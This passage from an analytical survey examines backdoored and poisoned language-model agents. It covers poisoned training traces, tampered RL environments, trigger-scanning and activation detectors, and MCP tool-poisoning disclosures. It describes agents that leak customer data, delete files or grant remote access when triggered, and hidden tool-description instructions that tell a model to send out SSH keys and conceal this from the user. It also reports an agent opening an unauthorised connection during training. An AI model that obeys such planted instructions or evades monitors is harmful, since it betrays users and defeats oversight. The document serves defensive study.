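In the first version, the attack on Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model on WebArena succeeded 99% of the time at a poison share of 5% and 100% at 25%, but only 39.8% at 50%. The researchers had saved several copies of each model during training and, as a developer would, kept the one that completed the most tasks. At the 50% share, that copy by chance had a weaker backdoor, while other copies from the same run leaked every time. Selecting a copy this way is therefore not a defence, but such a routine decision can greatly change the reported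 success rate.

### Screening the traces before training

A developer who buys traces can at least inspect them. The researchers tried this with guardrail models, classifiers that companies place around a language model to catch jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmful content. They tested two, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, in the first version of the paper and four in the revised version.

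In one of the revised results, the true positive rate was 4.3% and the false positive rate was 6.3%. Suppose a developer applies that screen to 4,000 clean samples and 200 poisoned ones:

- Poisoned samples caught: 0.043 × 200 ≈ 9
- Clean samples wrongly flagged: 0.063 × 4,000 = 252

The developer discards 261 samples, of which about 3% (about 8) are poisoned. Picking 261 samples at random would have removed about 12 poisoned ones. Because the screen removes a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the dataset rises slightly, from 4.76% to 4.86%.

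The first version's results are no better. On the WebArena data, LlamaFirewall flagged 7.0% of the poisoned samples and 7.7% of the clean ones, while Granite Guardian flagged less than 1% of either. On the tau-Bench data, neither tool flagged any poisoned samples. The LlamaFirewall figures come from that version's table, but its text gives 16.6% and 16.9%, so the exact rates are uncertain. With either pair of figures, LlamaFirewall could not tell poisoned samples from clean ones.

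This failure is not very surprising, because guardrail models check for text that is suspicious in itself. The poisoned traces contain a harmless-looking passage followed by a correctly formatted tool call, with no instruction to misbehave. The call is malicious because the customer never asked for it.

Simply counting the tools and outside addresses that appear in the traces might work better than a classifier. A developer could list them all and ask what each is for. An agent that handles shop orders has no obvious reason to send customer records to an unknown server, so a hundred traces in which it does would stand out. This would only work for malicious actions that look out of place in the dataset as a whole.

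The attack on tau-Bench had a steep threshold and hardly worked with 80 poisoned samples, so a filter would not have to remove all of them to make the attack largely ineffective. It would have to remove 20 samples out of 100, or 120 out of 200 (60%). This is much easier than the near-perfect filtering that pretraining seems to need, but a screen that catches 4.3% would still fall far short.

### Watching the finished agent

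The researchers also ran the two guardrail models alongside agents whose fine-tuning data was 50% poisoned. Each guardrail checked every observation and action, and stopped the task if it flagged one. On tau-Bench, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with both guardrails. On WebArena, it fell from 100% to 80.9% with LlamaFirewall and to 95.2% with Granite Guardian.

Then they replaced the guardrails with general-purpose models, using three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, as judges of the agent's actions:

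| Judge | WebArena, true positives | WebArena, false positives | tau-Bench, true positives | tau-Bench, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini was perfect on one benchmark, but on tau-Bench it flagged most of the harmless actions and none of the malicious ones. The full-size GPT-5 missed most of the leaks on both benchmarks. Only GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, did better than chance on tau-Bench, but it would have interrupted more than half of the harmless work.

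Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to context. An API call (a request from one program to another) is not malicious in itself, so a judge has to know what the user wanted and what the agent has already done. They call for monitors that weigh each action against the whole history of the task.

That conclusion is sensible, but two details of the experiment offer other explanations. First, the WebArena judge's instructions listed attempts to send data out as something to look for, but the tau-Bench judge's instructions did not, even though the poisoned agent was sending data out. Second, the researchers themselves had added the API call to the web agent's actions, so harmless WebArena tasks may hardly ever have used it. If so, a rule that blocked every such call would have scored as well as GPT-5 mini. The experiment shows that a judge's performance can swing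 from perfect to useless between two settings, but not how well a carefully instructed judge could do, and newer models may well do better.

### Starting from a model that is already backdoored

If the publisher of a base model has planted a backdoor in it, the finished agent can be dangerous even when the developer's own traces are clean.

To test this, Boisvert and colleagues took models they had fine-tuned on half-poisoned data and trained them further on clean data only. Attack success stayed above 90% on tau-Bench after 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples, and near 100% on WebArena after thousands. The agents also got better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer would see the training work as intended. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attack success was still 100% after fine-tuning with a method that needs less computing power, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a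 small set of additional ones.

Later training had also left backdoors in place in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, and in *BadAgent* and *Sleeper Agents*.

The test conditions favored the backdoor, though. The starting models had learned from data that was half poison, which makes the backdoor about as strong as this method can produce. In the full fine-tuning on tau-Bench, the researchers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor, and went through the data twice rather than five times. Only 70 of the clean samples came from the airline tasks used for testing, and the rest came from a general collection of tool-use examples. A developer who used a higher learning rate, more passes and more relevant data might weaken the backdoor more, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

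The researchers then tried Watch the Weights, a detector by Zhong and Raghunathan that monitors a model's internal activity while the model works and raises an alarm when that activity departs from normal. The detector needs harmless data to establish what is normal, so the researchers gave it 1,000 samples for tau-Bench and 10,000 for WebArena.

The detector caught every malicious task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on tau-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Because it flagged every task on WebArena, its perfect detection rate there doesn't show that it can tell malicious tasks from harmless ones.

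Boisvert and colleagues trace the false alarms to the calibration data. On tau-Bench, that data consisted mostly of general tool-use examples and included few airline tasks, so the detector flagged ordinary airline tasks as unusual. A developer with many trustworthy examples from the right domain might get much better results. But an agent's tasks change constantly, and each new kind could set off the same false alarms.

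### When the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can poison as much of its training data as they like, whereas a data vendor has to rely on a small share of poisoned traces. In *Kerkoporta*, the November 2026 paper on coding agents, Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses all the fine-tuning data and the training method, then releases the model for anyone to download. After release, the attacker can't control who uses the model, which harness they run it in, or what work they give it.

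The researchers backdoored two recent Qwen3.5 reasoning models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Both are small enough to run on consumer hardware, which makes them attractive to download. The trigger reaches the model in a tool's output, for example when the agent reads a file. The model then makes a malicious tool call, which the harness executes like any other. Separate versions deleted the user's working files, passed the user's commands to the attacker, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

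On held-out coding tasks similar to the training data, the attack succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time at the two doses that the researchers studied most closely. On five public code repositories that the models had not trained on, the dose mattered much more. The percentages below give the number of poisoned traces relative to the roughly 2,400 clean ones:

| Poison rate | Poisoned traces | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
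|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | up to about 240 | 0% |
| 25% | about 600 | 33–63% |
| 50% | about 1,200 | 84–95% |

The highest figure, 96.2%, came from the 4-billion-parameter model at the 50% rate, after a further round of training. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 83.8%, also after a further round. The false-trigger rate was zero in eleven of the twelve main conditions and 5% in the other.

Compared with the 100 samples on tau-Bench, these numbers suggest that a minor data supplier would find it much harder to compromise a modern coding agent than a small customer-service agent. Part of the gap comes from how the attacks were tested. Boisvert and colleagues got their low-dose results on tasks much like the training tasks. Syros and colleagues also saw some success on familiar tasks at poisoning rates that produced none on unfamiliar repositories. Results on unfamiliar repositories are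 more relevant because a deployed coding agent works mostly on code that its developer never saw. However, Syros and colleagues' zero result applies to one way of building poisoned data and does not prove that lower doses are safe.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers used a short period of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. They report that it recovered most or all of the loss. That is fair for the smaller model, which fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, then recovered to 40.9%. On an easier terminal benchmark, it ended above its original score. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified and scored 47.3% after the reinforcement learning. It shows a recovery only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. A user would notice these timeouts but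 might attribute them to a slow model.

Attack success barely changed during this extra training, which is the more important finding for defenders. Rewarding a model for good work did not remove the backdoor, and neither did clean fine-tuning in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments.

The backdoor also survived a change of harness, so switching gives users only a little incidental protection. The researchers prepared the poisoned traces with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, where the two models averaged 97% and 91%. The same models reached 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and 37% and 63% in Codex. The drop in Codex probably reflects its different format for running shell commands.

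In another version, the researchers tied the backdoor to one harness. When that harness offered a particular tool, the backdoor worked in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger one. It never worked when the tool was missing or the model ran in another harness, Pi. Someone who tested the downloaded model in a different harness could therefore use the actual trigger and still see nothing wrong.

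These models mention the trigger and the malicious call in their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning before the harness runs the call might stop the attack. Syros and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and they cite other work in which backdoored models produced harmless-looking reasoning. They recommend checking where a model comes from, testing it in the harness where it will run, and giving it as few privileges as possible.

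### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Someone who downloads a model has its weights but usually not the data it was trained on. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal poisoning, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a certain phrase makes a small model agree with whatever answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, the model's accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning.

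*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known attempt to avoid guessing the trigger, a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. According to the team's own account, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. This can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tries each one in a prompt.

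A real trigger leaves signs inside the model. The trigger's words attract the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word) almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less random, because the trigger pushes the model toward one fixed response. The scanner scores each string on such signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

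The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because the team found that a partial or corrupted version often activates the backdoor too. In some models, a single token of the trigger is enough. The scanner also doesn't require any information about what the backdoor does, which matters to someone checking an unfamiliar download.

According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It was less reliable when the output varied, reconstructing a working trigger for most but not all of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

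The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in twenty, it would still have about an even chance of clearing all 13 (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). This uncertainty matters when scanning a public repository where almost every model is clean. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner requires a model's weights, so it cannot check models offered only through an API. The company recommends using it as one layer of defense among several.

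The scanner depends on the model leaking something useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by a subject, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, instead of a fixed string. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test covered only the leaking step, not the complete scanner, but a topic or tone probably leaves much less to memorise than an unusual phrase does.

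### Wider tests of trigger recovery

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested whether a defender could recover the triggers. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but does not have the training data or a clean version of the model, and cannot be sure that a backdoor exists.

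Three of the methods they tested search automatically for an input that produces the misbehaviour. None found a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. This result is confusing for the defender, because the search produces bad behaviour but the defender learns nothing about who put it there.

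A much simpler method tries a long list of candidate strings one at a time and ranks them by how often the misbehaviour follows. It worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. The result is useful because it shows that a defender can recognise a trigger by trying it, but it doesn't show that a defender can find one that is missing from the list.

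Testing every possible trigger takes far more model runs as triggers get longer. Each candidate needs about 150 test prompts, so testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million runs. Testing all ordered pairs of those tokens would take 24,000² × 150, or about 86 billion. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors tolerate inexact triggers, which would make the search easier because part of a trigger may be enough. That tolerance would not help with a trigger that has no fixed wording, such as the mention of a particular person, which Hughes and colleagues also test.

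The researchers conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. They found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, and suggest treating this as a warning sign even when the trigger is unknown. Their backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, misjudge whether a request was safe, or write negatively. None involved a tool call, so it is uncertain whether an agent backdoored to leak data would also become easier to jailbreak.

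Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find semantic triggers, such as a statement about the date, by working backwards from the malicious action through the model's internal activity. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Catching the moment of activation

A defender may not need to know a backdoor's trigger if the model's internal activity reveals that the backdoor is about to act. Matsuoka cites experiments in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of known sleeper-agent models to detect imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random malicious case a higher score than a random harmless one. Some of these classifiers were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

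That score is far better than any trigger search achieves, but the researchers had built the models themselves and knew that each had a backdoor. Watch the Weights also works on internal activity and also caught everything, but its false positive rate made it unusable once the agent's tasks differed from the calibration data. A high score on a controlled set of prompts does not show how a detector would perform after such a change.

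*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a backdoor that switches them from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers separated the models' internal activity into distinct features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour, which complicates switching a backdoor off. The researchers had to suppress different features to stop the change of language. Their comparison also started from prompts that contained the known trigger, which a defender would not have.

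It may be possible to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Matsuoka points to a form of training that disturbs the model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well. In the models tested, this removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did. Nobody has shown that it works on a coding agent with a backdoored tool call.

The same gap exists for the scanner, since Syros and colleagues report no scan of the Kerkoporta models. That gap should be fairly easy to close, because three of the scanner's developers also worked on Kerkoporta. The models have 4 and 9 billion parameters, within the range the scanner has handled, and their malicious tool calls are fixed outputs, the kind it detects best. A useful test would include the version tied to one harness, with and without that harness's tool list in the prompt, because the right trigger in the wrong setting might produce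 an ordinary response and lead the scanner to pass the model as clean.

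## Tampered websites and tools during the collection of training data

A developer who buys no traces and starts from a trustworthy model can still get a poisoned agent if the teacher that records the traces uses tampered websites or tools. Boisvert and colleagues call this attack "environment poisoning". The developer's own teacher produces the poisoned examples, so the attacker never has to alter the dataset directly.

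### From a tampered page to a trained habit

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), training on a teacher's recordings appeals to developers partly because the teacher's work is finished before the student's training begins, so they can filter, rebalance and reuse the recordings. Reuse also allows one bad recording session to affect several students.

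The attack works only if the teacher reads the planted instruction during an ordinary task and obeys it. The resulting trace must then pass the developer's quality checks before the developer fine-tunes the student on it.

Boisvert and colleagues write the tampered observation as o† = (o, t, j), where o is the ordinary content, t is the trigger and j is the injected instruction. The attack needs a teacher that responds to o† with the malicious action a†. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which in its usual form means minimising

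L(θ) = −Σₖ log π_θ(aₖ | hₖ)

Here aₖ is the teacher's action at step k and hₖ is everything the teacher had seen by then. The formula treats every recorded action as correct, so an action that a stranger's text induced counts as much as one the teacher took on the user's behalf.

A survey of attacks on fine-tuning, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), calls this "environment-mediated poisoning" and describes the attacker's only task as embedding triggers in the environment. This understates the difficulty, because a trigger alone has no effect on an unpoisoned teacher. The attacker also needs an instruction that the teacher will follow. The attack therefore starts as a prompt injection, and a teacher that resists the injection produces no poisoned traces.

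### Two poisoned collections

On tau-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, the researchers assumed the attacker controls one of the teacher's tools. The tool's output included an instruction to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. In the resulting dataset, 200 of 4,000 samples (5%) were poisoned.

On WebArena, the researchers put the instruction into web pages. They collected traces with NNetNav, a method in which hundreds of agents with different assigned personalities explore websites without a set task. Every four steps, another model read a summary of what the agent had done and wrote a goal to match. A further model then scored how much sense the trace made for that goal, and the researchers kept only the traces with high scores. The exploring agents, the goal-writing model and the scoring model all used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. About 54,000 samples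 remained after filtering, of which 1,242 (2.3%) were poisoned.

| | tau-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Poisoned samples | 200 of 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
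| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

Getting past two model-based filters is a meaningful result, but both filters checked traces for coherence, not for unsafe actions. A trace can still score high if the agent leaks the user's goal and then continues sensibly.

It is hard to say how much of the web an attacker would have to control. WebArena's sites are copies that researchers host themselves, so Boisvert and colleagues could insert their text anywhere. A real attacker would have to own or alter sites that the developer's teacher happens to visit often enough to supply about one sample in 43. Graf and colleagues estimated the equivalent chance for comments in a pretraining crawl, but there is no such estimate for trace collection. Boisvert and colleagues don't report how often the teacher obeyed the text or how many poisoned traces the filters removed.

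As with directly poisoned traces, the fair comparison for task success is a student trained on clean data. The clean-trained Qwen student scored 41.7%, and the 43.8% here is within its margin of error, so the poison did no visible harm to performance on ordinary tasks. There is no clean-trained score for the Llama student.

### Is this only prompt injection?

The researchers tested the students with the same text that had fooled the teacher. That text is an open instruction, so any agent might obey it, whether or not it was trained on poisoned traces. Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the "before" figures in the table. The text worked on the student 17% and 41% of the time before fine-tuning, and 100% and 91.65% afterwards.

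The answer is good but incomplete, because fine-tuning teaches the student both how to do the job and how to respond to the injected text. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train a student on clean traces and test it with the same injected text.

On tau-Bench the missing control probably matters little. The untrained Qwen model could already use the tools fairly well, and clean customer-service traces alone seem unlikely to take it from 17% to 100%. The control's importance is less clear on WebArena, where the untrained Llama model completed almost no tasks. That model may sometimes have failed to carry out the injected instruction for the same reason it failed at the tasks. Clean training would have made it better at browsing, and perhaps also at following injected instructions, so some of the 51-point rise may not be due to the poison.

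Because the tests reuse the injected text from training, they don't show whether the students learned to obey only that text or became more obedient to injected instructions in general. If they obey only that text, a developer who knew it could block it. General obedience would be much worse for the user and much harder to repair. A test with unrelated injections would distinguish the two possibilities, but the published results cover only one text per benchmark.

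The formal description separates the trigger t from the instruction j, but in the experiment one text served as both. This makes the attack weaker than the direct poisoning of traces, where a harmless-looking passage was enough to set off the leak. Here the attacker has to show the agent an overt instruction twice, once during collection and again after deployment. In return, the injection becomes more reliable. On tau-Bench, an injection that would have failed five times out of six now works every time. Boisvert and colleagues' summary, that an attacker can make models more vulnerable to prompt injection in this way, fits the evidence better than calling the result a hidden backdoor.

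### Screening the recorded traces

An overt instruction should be easier to spot in the training data than a harmless-looking trigger. The researchers ran four guardrail models over the traces:

| Guardrail | WebArena, true positives | WebArena, false positives | tau-Bench, true positives | tau-Bench, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
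| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

AprielGuard had caught only 3.2% of the poisoned web samples when the trigger was a harmless passage, so the open instruction greatly raised its detection rate. The other guardrails' rates fell, and Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected text "jailbreaks" them. The evidence for this is thin, because those guardrails had caught almost none of the poisoned web samples before. On that data, Granite Guardian's rate fell from 0.11% to zero and Qwen3Guard's from 0.99% to zero.

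The paper gives 372 as the number of poisoned samples that AprielGuard would leave in the web data, which corresponds to a catch rate rounded to 70%. The reported rate of 69.3% would leave about 381 (0.307 × 1,242). Either number is about 0.7% of the remaining data.

The researchers argue that this is still enough, because 225 samples had some effect in their experiments on directly poisoned traces, but that is a low standard for "enough". In those experiments, 454 samples gave 99.1% attack success, and 381 falls between these two amounts. Those experiments also used a different trigger and different text. Nobody fine-tuned a student model on the filtered data, so the attack success rate is unknown.

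The calculation also assumes that the developer deletes the flagged samples and trains on the rest without investigating. AprielGuard would have flagged about 861 poisoned web samples. A developer who opened a few of them would have found the same instruction in each, and could then have searched the whole dataset for it or removed every trace from the affected sites. In the earlier test, AprielGuard wrongly flagged 0.62% of the clean web samples. At that rate it would also have flagged about 330 clean samples here, too few to hide the pattern. Deleting only the flagged samples would still leave enough poisoned ones to be dangerous, but inspecting them would very likely have exposed this attack.

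On tau-Bench, the researchers calculate that GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples in the dataset. It would also discard half of the clean ones, raising the poisoned share from 5% to about 7.7%. Most of its flags were for customers' addresses and card numbers, which are normal in this kind of work. AprielGuard looks worse in the table but would be more useful to a developer willing to check flagged samples by hand. It would flag about 19 poisoned samples and 247 clean ones, few enough for a person to read, and about one in 14 would contain the instruction.

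A developer could also record which sites and tools each trace used, so that discovering a tampered one makes it possible to find every trace that used it. Boisvert and colleagues call for data curation of this general kind but did not test any.

### Older teachers and sound teachers

The teachers that Boisvert and colleagues name, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both date from 2024. This matters more here than in the other training-data attacks, because the teacher has to be fooled first. The number of poisoned samples is roughly

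encounters with the text × share the teacher obeys × share that passes the filters

If a newer teacher followed the injected text a tenth as often, the 200 poisoned samples on tau-Bench would shrink to about 20. In the experiments on directly poisoned traces, 40 samples had no effect. That threshold may not carry over exactly, since the student here starts out following the injected text 17% of the time. Still, a teacher that resists injection also helps protect the students trained on its data.

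The size of the student model limits the attack less. With directly poisoned traces at the same 5% rate, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Filtering the traces is more likely to work against a tampered page than against an unsafe teacher model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with destructive habits passed them to its students even through filtered traces. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and by 20.0 points over a control in another, though results varied a lot between training runs. A teacher that misbehaved only on a trigger did not pass on that behaviour. In environment poisoning, the teacher's weights are sound and the problem comes from what it read, so removing the traces in which it followed the tampered page's instructions should be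 enough.

### Tampered environments in reinforcement learning

Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but many developers now follow it with reinforcement learning. At that stage the agent learns from its own attempts rather than from a teacher that an attacker could mislead. The environment supplies what the agent sees and usually the grader that scores it, so whoever builds the environment can influence both.

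Outside companies build many of these environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this market for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They describe contracts of six or seven figures per quarter and simulated copies of websites at about $20,000 each. Suppliers sell the same environment to several AI companies because an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much. Customers also use the environments to produce traces for supervised training, which exposes them to the attack described above. A tampered environment could thus affect several developers, either through training in the environment itself or through training on its traces. The interviewees worried mainly about reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and the article reports no concerns about suppliers cheating their customers.

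There appears to be no published experiment in which a supplier's tampered environment plants a backdoor in a language-model agent through reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence is *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first used poisoned fine-tuning data to give two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a slight tendency to forward questions to an attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on clean tasks with an untampered grader, while the server remained accessible to the models.

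The server returned correct answers, so using it paid. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training strengthens whatever the model did in attempts with a positive advantage. Suppose one attempt in a group of four consults the server and gets the answer right, while the other three fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so the model learns to consult the server.

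In Qwen3-8B, the rate on training tasks stayed at zero for 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. On unfamiliar questions, the rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a version of the backdoor that required a trigger, they were about 30% and 73% when the trigger was present. A developer who tested the models just before reinforcement learning would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

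Lai and colleagues also had the server insert a product recommendation into its answers. After training, Qwen3-8B named the brand in 68% of its answers to related questions, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. This is the closest counterpart to environment poisoning, since text from an outside party, read during training, changed the model's later behaviour. This part of the attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the request as an attempt at advertising and refused to copy the recommendation. A teacher that reacted this way to a tampered page would produce no poisoned trace. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 still forwarded questions to the server.

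The attack is difficult to set up because the attacker must already have poisoned an earlier stage of training, and the agent must have open network access during training. When Lai and colleagues used a lower dose of poison in the earlier stage, reinforcement learning did not amplify the backdoor. Of the two conditions, open network access is easier for a developer to remove.

Boisvert and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning is unlikely to remove their backdoors and may even reinforce them. These results suggest that the first claim is well founded and the second doubtful. If four attempts all complete the customer's order and two of them also leak data, all four have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training favours neither behaviour. Lai and colleagues likewise say that rewards amplify a planted behaviour only if it scores better than the alternatives, which a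 plain data leak does not. The backdoors of Hu and colleagues and of Syros and colleagues also changed little during reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning may weaken backdoors more. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which follows an inherited agent backdoor through both stages, reports substantial erosion during fine-tuning.

Other studies each cover part of the risk. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in chat models with 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the reinforcement-learning data, without changing the automatic grader. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed that a customer of a commercial training service can supply an environment that removes a model's safety training, but there the attacker is the model's own user. The threat from malicious suppliers is better established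 outside language models. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes malicious simulators that plant backdoors without changing the rewards, and the backdoors carried over to real robots. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies a ready-made agent for the victim to practise against, and corrupting 3% of the data produced a peak attack success rate above 90%. These systems are much simpler than language-model agents, but the results are evidence against the idea that an untampered reward protects training.

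Monitoring during reinforcement learning is weak. Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, flagged 13 of 409 attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the 13 involved the attacker's server. Only one of the 22 flags from a language model acting as a general auditor was correct. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the behaviour. They also point to ROME, an agent from Alibaba that opened an unauthorised outside connection during reinforcement learning without an attacker's help. The training monitors missed it, and Alibaba found out from firewall alerts.

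A stricter environment would have blocked all access to the attacker's server. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a design in which every outgoing request goes to a gateway that records it and forwards nothing, and the grader relies only on signed records that the agent cannot alter. This design is meant to stop agents from cheating. It offers less protection against a dishonest supplier, who writes the tasks and the grader and could build the tampering into either.

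## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

An attacker can make an agent act against its user by hiding instructions in a tool's description, without influencing the agent's training. They only have to publish a tool server and get somebody to connect to it. Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack on 1 April 2025 and named it tool poisoning.

### The Invariant Labs disclosure

An agent's harness normally requests a server's list of tools and copies their descriptions into the model's context before the model calls any of them. The model receives the full descriptions, but the user typically sees only a name or short summary, so an attacker can use a description to give the model instructions that the user never reads.

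Invariant Labs tested hidden instructions on Cursor, a popular coding agent, using a server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read some of the user's private files, pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and not tell the user. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the server a configuration file, which often contains passwords for other services, and an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to remote machines. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of it, and even the expanded view left out the SSH key.

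Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the disclosure's two authors, also published his own account. In his version, the tool requested the public key, which is not secret, rather than the private key described in the company's post. The tool also requested the configuration file in both versions, so the leak was serious either way.

A second experiment connected Cursor to two servers. The trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and the malicious server provided the adding tool, whose description now contained a false rule about how to use the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It never had to call the adding tool. In the log, the change of address appeared only in the inputs of the email call. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

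Shadowing works because, as Beurer-Kellner explains, most clients join all the tool descriptions into a single prompt. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, the context at the first step is roughly

c₁ = s ⊕ d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ … ⊕ dₙ ⊕ u

where s is the standing instructions, d₁ to dₙ are the descriptions of the n tools, and u is the user's request. The model chooses each action from the whole of this text. Nothing restricts d₁ to decisions about tool 1.

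The two experiments show that the attack is possible, but they used only one client, and the post gives no success rates. It recommends showing users the full descriptions, putting stricter boundaries between servers, and checking a fingerprint of each description so that a server cannot change it after approval.

### Why approving each call does not stop the attack

Under the MCP specification, a person should be able to refuse any tool call. Later the same month, the security company Trail of Bits argued in *Jumping the line* that this does not solve the problem of hidden instructions, because approval takes place when the model calls a tool, and by then the tool's description has already influenced the model. The company calls the attack "line jumping" for this reason.

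In one test, a malicious server's description gave the model a false account of the user's operating system. Claude Desktop and the other clients tested then altered the shell commands they ran through other tools, giving everyone on the machine access to the user's home folder. The clients never called the malicious server, so the user had no chance to refuse such a call. The protocol is also supposed to keep servers isolated from one another, but the model followed one server's description when using another server's tools, so the attack needed no connection between the servers.

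The user could still have noticed the altered command, but Trail of Bits doubts that many would. Several coding tools let users turn on automatic execution, and people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they are poor judges of an unfamiliar command. Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) and found that five did not check the text of descriptions at all. Approval dialogs don't help much either. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input in theirs, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long input.

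Trail of Bits shows that approval cannot keep the model from being influenced, but approval can still help. Stealing the key and redirecting the email both required a tool call, so a dialog that showed the complete inputs would have given an attentive user a fair chance of catching them. Approval fails completely only if the harm needs no tool call. Trail of Bits describes two such cases, a description that makes the model write subtly insecure code and one that makes it play down security warnings, but reports no test of either.

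Automated monitoring can also miss poisoned tools. In guidance from June 2026, Microsoft describes an example in which a finance agent leaks unpaid invoices through a poisoned tool. The company in the example had approved the tool, its analyst was entitled to see the invoices, and the outgoing call went to a permitted server, so a monitor that examined each step separately would find nothing wrong. Microsoft recommends reviewing any change to a tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own standing instructions. It also says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, though it gives no details of any victim.

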